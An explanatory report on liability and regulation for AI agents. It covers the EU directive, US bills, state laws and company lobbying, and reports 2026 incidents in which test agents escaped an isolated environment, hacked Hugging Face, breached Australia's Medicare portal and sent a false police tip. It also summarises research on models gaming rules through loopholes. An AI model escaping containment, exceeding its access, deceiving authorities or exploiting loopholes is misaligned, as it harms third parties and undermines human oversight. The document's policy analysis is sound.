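A person harmed by a defective product does not have to show that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The maker remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the claimant shows this was likely. Courts can also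 order companies to disclose evidence.

Foreseeability still matters a little. In most cases a maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is harder than arguing that nobody at the company expected it. Member states may restrict this defence.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property unless the claimant uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work at all. If a defective agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. The directive gives no compensation if the agent deletes a company's accounts or books a traveller on an overpriced flight. A separate proposal would have made some negligence claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

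### Two checks on the idea of a legal vacuum

Old wording sometimes covers a new technology easily. On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices were already subject to the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That 1991 law generally requires callers to have the recipient's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The same rule covers an AI agent that calls people's mobile phones in a synthetic voice.

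The FCC could act so fast because it only had to interpret two or three words, and it had been studying AI and robocalls since the previous November. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which was illegal regardless of whose voice he used. Its ruling on AI voices is less secure than a statute because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

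*The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society* (2020), a doctoral dissertation by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, systematically searched the literature for gaps that AI had opened in American regulation and found 50. Gutierrez judged only six of them (12 per cent) to be novel. In the others, some law already existed but was uncertain, out of date or aimed at the wrong things.

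The review came out before companies sold agents based on large language models, and it counts the gaps researchers had written about without weighing their importance. The six novel gaps could do more harm than the other 44. Uncertainty about whether an old law applies can also let a company operate freely for years, as it did for Uber under the taxi rules. But if agents follow the review's pattern, judges interpreting existing laws will settle more of the early disputes than legislators passing bills on agents.

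## AI agent incidents and the lawmakers' response, 2025 to 2026

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was about an agent that did what its users asked. In the incidents that brought AI agents to Congress's attention in 2026, agents broke into computers or misled the police without being told to.

### Four incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. It had been testing advanced models, and the agents had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the independent evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

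Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers still disagreed in early October about whether anyone could be charged. Under the CFAA, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the CFAA in its current form. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, replied that only the first company to have such an accident can say it did not know its agents might do this.

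In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November 2026. The breach led the government to plan new rules.

Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

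In early October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Within days, the White House responded by warning the whole industry.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration already preferred liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of control. American officials urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

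On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that delayed. The statement resembles the informal threats by the FDA and the FCC that Cortez studied.

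A lawsuit over harm caused by an AI agent may not make anyone pay, because few precedents show how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The other weakness is that victims cannot sue over a breach they have not discovered. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Ohm said that no law required AI companies to report when hackers broke into their most advanced models or hostile powers exploited them. Senator Ruben Gallego noted that there was no general duty to report rogue models and no common way to shut them down.

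### Four bills on responsibility

None of the main federal bills on agents had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would be responsible | Standard | Registration or identification | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developer, and sometimes the deployer | Lack of reasonable care, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Foreign developers must name a US representative | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
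| S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act (Warner) | The company providing the agent | Duties of loyalty, security and ordinary care | Providers must register with the FTC | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developer and operator, with criminal as well as civil penalties | Developer: no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known. Operator: knew | None announced | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
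| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developer | Liable even if it took reasonable care | None announced | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |

The differences are easiest to see in a single example. Suppose a dentist asks an agent to find cheaper gloves, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to copy its price list. The supplier spends $40,000 on repairs.

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the supplier could sue the developer for the $40,000, because the bill, unlike much negligence law, covers purely financial losses. To prove that the developer had designed the agent carelessly, the supplier would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not avoid liability by saying it had never built the agent to hack. The developer would also be liable,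 no matter how careful it had been, if the supplier proved that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

The dentist, as the deployer, would normally owe nothing. She would be liable only if she had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The conditions about the developer give businesses a reason to avoid agents from obscure companies. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive their customers' rights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

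The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the CFAA. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarizes its main terms. The developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The dentist would be liable only if she knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

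This would address the intent problem Bailey described. After the Hugging Face incident, few developers of advanced agents could claim they had no reason to expect hacking, so most trials would probably focus on which safeguards are reasonable, and no industry standard yet settles that. Bailey also had a broader doubt about changing the CFAA, which is meant to apply equally to every technology.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft would set the simplest rule for the supplier. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and that a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care. A court would therefore not have to decide what a careful developer does. But a developer might have to pay for harm it could not have prevented, including some that a customer helped cause by giving the agent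 too much access.

### A separate door for shopping agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a different purpose. He wants to keep a few large companies from dominating the market for agents (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, 2026). Warner released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill would give people a right to delegate their online accounts to an agent. A large shopping site would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as the customer, and could not favour its own agent, so Amazon could no longer turn away a rival's agent at will. In return, the agent would have to follow the customer's instructions, keep records of its actions and avoid conflicts of interest. Its provider could not use the customer's data for advertising. The FTC could fine a provider that broke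 these duties or remove it from the register.

Registered agents would access a site through a separate interface, where the site could check their identity and block dangerous ones. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that operate the customer's own browser, which is how Perplexity's assistant reached Amazon. The bill also does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a customer asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the customer expected, the customer, hotel, website and agent's provider would still have to argue over who should pay.

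Registration would also have done little about the Hugging Face incident. The agents involved were models under test, so a register of agents that shop for consumers would not have included them.

Other bills address that problem more directly. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to do security testing before they release advanced models, but would leave incident reporting voluntary.

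The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. These would include a continuous inventory of the agents on a network and tamper-proof logs of each agent's actions. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Lawler, reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Its supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox.

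Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House in calling for new AI rules. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Dick Durbin, who introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley, is retiring from the Senate.

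### Whether states may go further

While Congress debated, the White House and much of the AI industry tried to limit state regulation. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. That attempt also failed.

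Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal consumer-protection law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. By late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling that settled the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State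 AI* (2026).

Colorado changed its law anyway. Its 2024 act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new act dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original act because businesses objected.

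Congress moved from debating whether to preempt state laws to debating how. A Senate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and preempt some state rules, but let states offer greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the draft Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). In exchange, it would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

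Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive actions. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. A state law that required reports within three days, but only when someone dies, would be harder to compare with the federal one. Congress would have to decide who judges whether such a law is more protective.

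Technology companies want a single set of rules for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association has led their side of the fight, which they lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. The companies' position will probably weaken in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

### Rules already in force

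Some binding rules applied to agents by December 2026, although legislators had written most of them for AI in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and anyone developing the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

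That law might not have required a report about the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk. An agent that gets into a government database and does little damage probably doesn't meet that definition. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it does not take effect until 2027.

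Texas has prohibited some AI practices since January 2026, including developing a system with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm. Because the law depends on intent, it has the same weakness as the CFAA when an agent acts unexpectedly. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm, which is more useful to victims, but they still have to prove the rest of their case.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives companies five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the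 risks of very large models. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its national plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The Medicare breach reopened the question of whether safeguards should be mandatory. By November 2026 the government was planning what Information Age called a crackdown, but had not yet introduced binding rules.

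### How the companies differ

The AI industry entered the 2026 elections with Leading the Future, a political committee modelled partly on the crypto industry's Fairshake. The committee raised about $125 million in 2025, mainly from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It supports candidates who want one national framework instead of separate state laws. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which concentrated on state elections.

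Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who favour stronger AI safeguards. The money on both sides came from people and companies with a stake in AI, but Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount in 2025. Despite its larger funding, Leading the Future did not secure preemption. After Democrats won the House, the leading House bill was moving towards protecting stronger state laws, though voters had many reasons besides AI to elect them.

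The companies had already taken similar positions in their lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state regulation of advanced models. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws that summer, and in September it endorsed California's transparency act before the governor signed it. It has said it would prefer a federal standard, but not one that removes state rules without replacing them. xAI sued Colorado.

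They also disagree about models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they improve transparency and help defenders. According to 葉, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted this. Rules on these models would affect the companies differently, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs them, while Anthropic keeps its own models closed and competes with the open ones.

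OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing commits a company to the code's reporting deadlines, while a company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's list is much longer, but that does not show that its agents misbehave more often. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not, and no common American rule defines which incidents companies must count. OpenAI's disclosures also varied in timing. It acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face announced it, while the Australian government did not hear about a June breach until September.

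## What the earlier cases predict for AI agents

OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025. If agents followed the median timing of the earlier cases, a court would issue the first binding rule in about 2027, a state or city in 2028 and a national government in 2035. The Ninth Circuit ruled provisionally on Perplexity's shopping assistant in August 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule. Closing times varied too much to predict exact dates reliably, so these predictions concern who acts first and who has to comply.

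| Prediction | Cases for | Cases against | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courts and lawmakers settle which agents may use a website before they settle who pays for an agent's mistakes | 9 | 5 | An appeals court or statute decides who pays before any access case reaches final judgment |
| A US state passes a law written for agents before Congress does | 13 | 4 | Congress passes one first |
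| The first duties fall on companies that supply or run agents, not on their customers | 15 | 2 | The first US law on agents makes the customer mainly liable |
| Attribution to the user fails once the company controls the act | 5 | 4 | A final ruling clears a company whose own servers chose and carried out the act |
| Loyal users protect shopping agents but not agents that break into computers | 6 | 2 | Legislators drop a hacking bill after a campaign by agents' users |

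The first three counts use the 17 timed cases, the fourth uses nine rulings on attribution to the user, and the fifth uses eight episodes in which a company needed its users' support. The same cases suggested the predictions, so the counts make the predictions look stronger than they are, and only the way agents are treated can test them.

### Who acts first, and against whom

Disputes over access should be settled first because Amazon can afford to sue. The median gap in the earlier cases took seven years to close. Five of the eight gaps that hurt an established industry or a government closed faster than that, and four of the other nine took longer. Five cases ran against this pattern, and three took exactly seven years. Shoppers may wait a long time for an answer because their losses are small. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator spent $31.43 of a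 reporter's money on eggs without permission, and a loss that small is unlikely to reach an appeals court.

A court, state or city made the first binding rule in nine of the 17 cases. In four more (steamboats, e-cigarettes, stablecoins and ticket bots), some states acted before the federal government. Neither happened with radio, cable, hemp or Britain's legal highs. States are already using general law against AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

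Congress could stop the states by preempting their laws, but this would depart from its past practice. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 was unprecedented, because Congress had never tried to override nearly all state laws on a new technology before deciding how to regulate it federally.

In 15 of the 17 cases, the first rule applied mainly to the company that sold or ran the product. The exceptions were New York's 2010 ban on short rentals, which applied to hosts, and the federal law on ticket bots, which applied to anyone who bypassed the purchase limits. Neither worked well, and officials later pursued Airbnb and Ticketmaster too.

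The earlier cases are less useful for predicting whether an agent's developer or its deployer will be held responsible, because one company usually filled both roles. Steamboat owners were held responsible for boilers they had not built, and stockbrokers for programs they had not written, which suggests that deployers will be responsible for their agents. But a steamboat owner could hire an engineer to test a boiler, whereas few businesses can examine a language model. Most likely, developers will be held responsible for break-ins and deployers for what their agents promise or buy, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

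Platforms will probably get duties later, when officials find that small developers are hard to catch. Payment firms are less certain to get duties, since none of the 17 first rules relied mainly on them. But they are in a similar position to stockbrokers, because most of an agent's purchases must pass through them.

### How long companies can say the customer did it

Whether a company controlled the act correctly predicts five of the nine rulings: the defeats of Napster, Aereo and Uber's European business, and the victories of Sony and Airbnb. It fails for Fortnightly, Teleprompter, Cablevision and Grokster. This record is weak support for the test, so contradictory rulings on agents would not be surprising.

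The argument should still get harder to make as agents become more independent, because users will make fewer of the decisions themselves. A customer who tells an agent to buy a particular pack of batteries has chosen nearly everything about the purchase, while a shopkeeper who tells an agent to keep the shelves full has not chosen the suppliers, prices or contract terms. Fortnightly's victory lasted eight years before Congress changed the law. Perplexity's could last as long for simple shopping assistants without helping a company whose agent runs the shop.

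Companies may also try to win politically by mobilising their customers. This worked for Uber in Virginia and New York and for Airbnb in San Francisco, but not for Napster, Aereo or Uber's self-driving cars, because they faced judges or had too few users. The defeats in Austin and Santa Monica are the two exceptions to this pattern. Millions of people may defend an agent that saves them money on Amazon, but a developer's customers have little reason to defend one that breaks into a hospital's computers and harms people who never chose to use it.

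### Ten doublings in three years

All these predictions assume that agents will resemble earlier products closely enough for the comparison to hold. The most obvious reason to doubt this is how fast agents are improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

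The legal gaps that states and cities closed lasted a median of three years. If the length of tasks AI models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the end of a three-year gap they would handle tasks of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Lawmakers who began drafting a rule for today's agents would finish it when agents could handle these much longer tasks.

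That result depends heavily on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error would change the thousandfold increase to between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. METR's early 2025 estimate of seven months, which Haykel cites, would give only a 35-fold increase. Over nine years, the length of the federal gap on e-cigarettes, the 3.6-month figure gives 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase, which is a good reason not to project it very far.

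Task length is also an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

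A computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, but much office work can't be checked this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a METR-style projection with figures from inside two AI companies. The projected time horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The comparison is rough because the projection relied on other benchmark scores, but the projected figure is more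 than 100 times either of the others.

None of these figures measures harm. The faulty program that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes was far simpler than any AI agent, but it was dangerous because it could trade shares without working limits. A much more capable agent that can read a calendar but cannot send, buy or delete anything has few ways to hurt anyone. Lawmakers would learn more about risk from what agents are permitted to do and how many are doing it than from how long a task they can finish.

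### Agents that look for loopholes

AI agents can read a statute and search it for gaps, which no earlier product could do. The security researcher Bruce Schneier has warned about this for years on his blog, Schneier on Security. *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020) compares tax law to software that takes in a year's financial information, produces a tax bill and contains bugs. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) argues that models which find hundreds of flaws in software should be about as good at finding tax loopholes. Schneier is confident that big investment banks are already trying this in secret, but offers no direct evidence.

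A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists may fight the change. If people find two loopholes a year in a body of law and each stays open for seven years, about 14 will be open at any time. If agents find 20 a year and legislators work no faster, the number will rise to about 140.

In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, Schneier worries more about loopholes that nobody asked an AI to find. A company might tell an agent to cut costs, and the agent might do so in a way that defeats the purpose of a safety rule without anyone noticing.

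In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could lead a language model to exploit loopholes. They built 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 of these, they took real regulations with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. A language model read the rules and the scoring method, then wrote a plan to get a high score. A second model worked out the plan's consequences and scored it. The researchers never told the first model to look for loopholes. They rewarded it for high-scoring plans that stayed within the rules, and added a new rule to block each loophole it found.

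The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that real lawmakers had closed. Blocking one loophole led the model to search for subtler ones, and this cycle never stabilized. Safety training did little to stop it, because models mostly refuse requests that sound harmful, and a request to get a good score doesn't sound harmful.

Without the extra training, the same model found 54 per cent of the loopholes when the researchers sampled as many plans from it as from the trained model. Most of the ability was therefore there before the training, and some of it may have come from reading about those loopholes. The trained model also found unintended strategies in invented rules set in fictional worlds, where memory would help less. But a simulated regulator is much easier to fool than a real one, who can ask questions or refuse to accept a technicality.

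In tax law, the evidence goes beyond simulations. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme asked leading language models to check, complete and invent strategies for reducing US tax. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. The researchers hope tax agencies will use such models to find abuse first. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that simulates taxpayers' choices, and suggests testing every new law this way. The prototype's weak point was translating legal text into formal rules, which even large language models did not do well enough.

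Lawmakers can also write rules that are harder to get round. *can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to principles such as "substance over form", which let a court look past the wording of a transaction to what it does. Courts did this with Howey's orange groves and Kalshi's sports contracts. But producers got round the 0.3 per cent limit on THC in hemp by making heavier gummies. Under broad principles, however, honest companies may not know whether they are breaking the law. Britain's broad ban on psychoactive substances led to two failed trials over laughing gas.

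### Harms that cross borders

No international agreement closed any of the 17 gaps. Each government or court acted within its own territory, which was usually enough because things like scooters and apartments stay within one country. But an AI agent can cause harm in a country where its developer has no office, as OpenAI's agent did when it breached the Australian Medicare portal.

E-cigarettes are the strongest warning among the earlier cases, because teenagers switched to a Chinese brand that lacked FDA approval. AI agents are even easier to import because they don't need to be physically shipped. But FTX's Japanese customers recovered their money early because Japan had required the exchange to keep customer money separate from its own. A country can protect its residents by setting conditions on a foreign company's local operations, without controlling its whole business.

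Some failures involve several companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the first setting, a company can switch off every agent. In the third, it can switch off only its own, even if the problem comes from their interactions with other people's agents. Stock exchanges had a version of this problem, but every order still passed through a registered broker, which has no equivalent on the open internet.

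### When nobody meant to do wrong

Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. Blycha and colleagues, who point out this limit, call it the legal attribution gap. The gap widens when, for example, two companies' agents agree to fix prices without any employee at either company knowing.

When earlier cases had no clear wrongdoer, lawmakers and regulators decided in advance who would be responsible, as the SEC did with stockbrokers. Without such a decision, blame can fall on the person closest to the harm, as it did on the employee in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian.

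Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that even this approach will fail. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) accepts that companies have long invested first and obtained legal approval later. He argues that AI reverses this order, because companies build the systems lawfully and the systems then act in ways that courts cannot class as legal or illegal. An agent is not a legal person, has no intentions a court would recognise and does not fear punishment. He adds that governments that come to depend on such systems will lose the ability to withdraw them.

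But boilers are not legal persons either, and Congress regulated them by punishing their owners and crews. Courts can do the same when an agent has a known owner, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that nobody owns or can find. Some software already runs on blockchains and holds its own funds, and Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A fine would not affect such a copy. Veitch is probably wrong about today's commercial agents, but the earlier cases offer little guidance on ownerless ones.

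### Is the general law enough?

*Law Proofing the Future* takes nearly the opposite view. Gregory Dickinson argues there that tort, contract, property and criminal law already apply to every new technology and treat everyone alike. Judges can develop them one case at a time, after seeing what happened, while a legislature must guess what will happen. New statutes also tend to favour the biggest companies. For example, when Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state.

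The Air Canada decision supports this view because the tribunal did not need a law on chatbots to reach it. Steamboats are the main evidence against it. Injured passengers could always sue, but boiler explosions fell sharply only after Congress required a pressure test. Better pumps also helped. Lawsuits also take longer to help people who do not know that an agent has entered their computers.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, makes a narrower case for existing law. Herbosch argues that developers should usually pay because they can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, but that a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and still relies on it should share the blame. Herbosch admits that victims will often struggle to prove that carelessness caused their loss, and borrows a solution from medical cases. If an agent's mistake costs a business $40,000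 and there is a 30 per cent chance that proper testing would have prevented it, the developer would pay 30 per cent, or $12,000. Herbosch would also treat bad training data like a manufacturing fault, so developers would be liable even if they had been careful.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crime, also wants to use liability but thinks it needs more strengthening. He has proposed strict liability for some AI harms, and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. He argues that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe after it happens, so courts have to make it pay for the risk earlier. Courts would find it difficult, however, to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not occur. Herbosch warns that liability imposed too readily could keep useful tools off the market.

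Haykel describes two other options: immunity for companies that accept outside audits, and a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. A fund would suit the reporter with the unwanted eggs, for whom recovering $31.43 matters more than setting a legal precedent. But it would do little to make agents safer unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

### Registration, obedience and preparation

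Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has argued that agents should have to register before they take part in the economy, much as companies do. Blycha and colleagues propose a detailed version in which each agent is linked to a responsible person or company, and a registry can withdraw its authority to act. Registration would help most where liability is weakest, because a victim would know whom to sue. California was able to cancel the registrations of Uber's 16 self-driving cars, which shows how quickly registration can work. It would help less with agents that escape during testing or whose makers never register them. Large companies would also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, an objection Dickinson makes to new statutes in general.

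Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors want developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. Such refusals could prevent harm as fast as agents act, without anyone having to find a culprit afterwards. Winter and Bullock favour a related rule that would let governments use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. But an agent that follows the letter of the law could still defeat the law's purpose by using legal loopholes, since the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment earned its rewards for plans that obeyed the written rules. Agents would also need rules for which country's law to obey and what to do when judges disagree about it.

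Winter and Bullock propose preparing now and avoiding heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. They want the government to protect employees who reveal dangers, fund government testing, hire more experts and require the largest developers to report on their models. They argue that these measures would cost companies very little. By their estimate, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want agencies to be able to update the definitions that determine which models a rule covers. A vetoed California bill from 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

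One objection to giving officials new powers is that they will look for reasons to use them, or abuse them against political opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and rely on legislators to supervise the rest. The e-cigarette case suggests that officials may also be too slow to act, since the FDA took seven years to use a power it already had. Information and expertise would have helped, but officials would still have had to decide to use that power.

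These proposals are more compatible than the disagreements between them suggest. Victims can use a register to find out whom to sue, and regulators can learn from reports that there is something to investigate. Neither would have much effect without liability or penalties. The earlier cases give the most support to naming a responsible company in advance and the least to relying on victims to discover the harm themselves.

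### Lessons for companies and lawmakers

A company that deploys agents can take several precautions without waiting for new law:

- Put spending and access limits outside the agent, and check that they cover every account. Knight Capital's did not.
- Make a named person read the warnings and give them the power to stop the system. At Knight, nobody acted on them.
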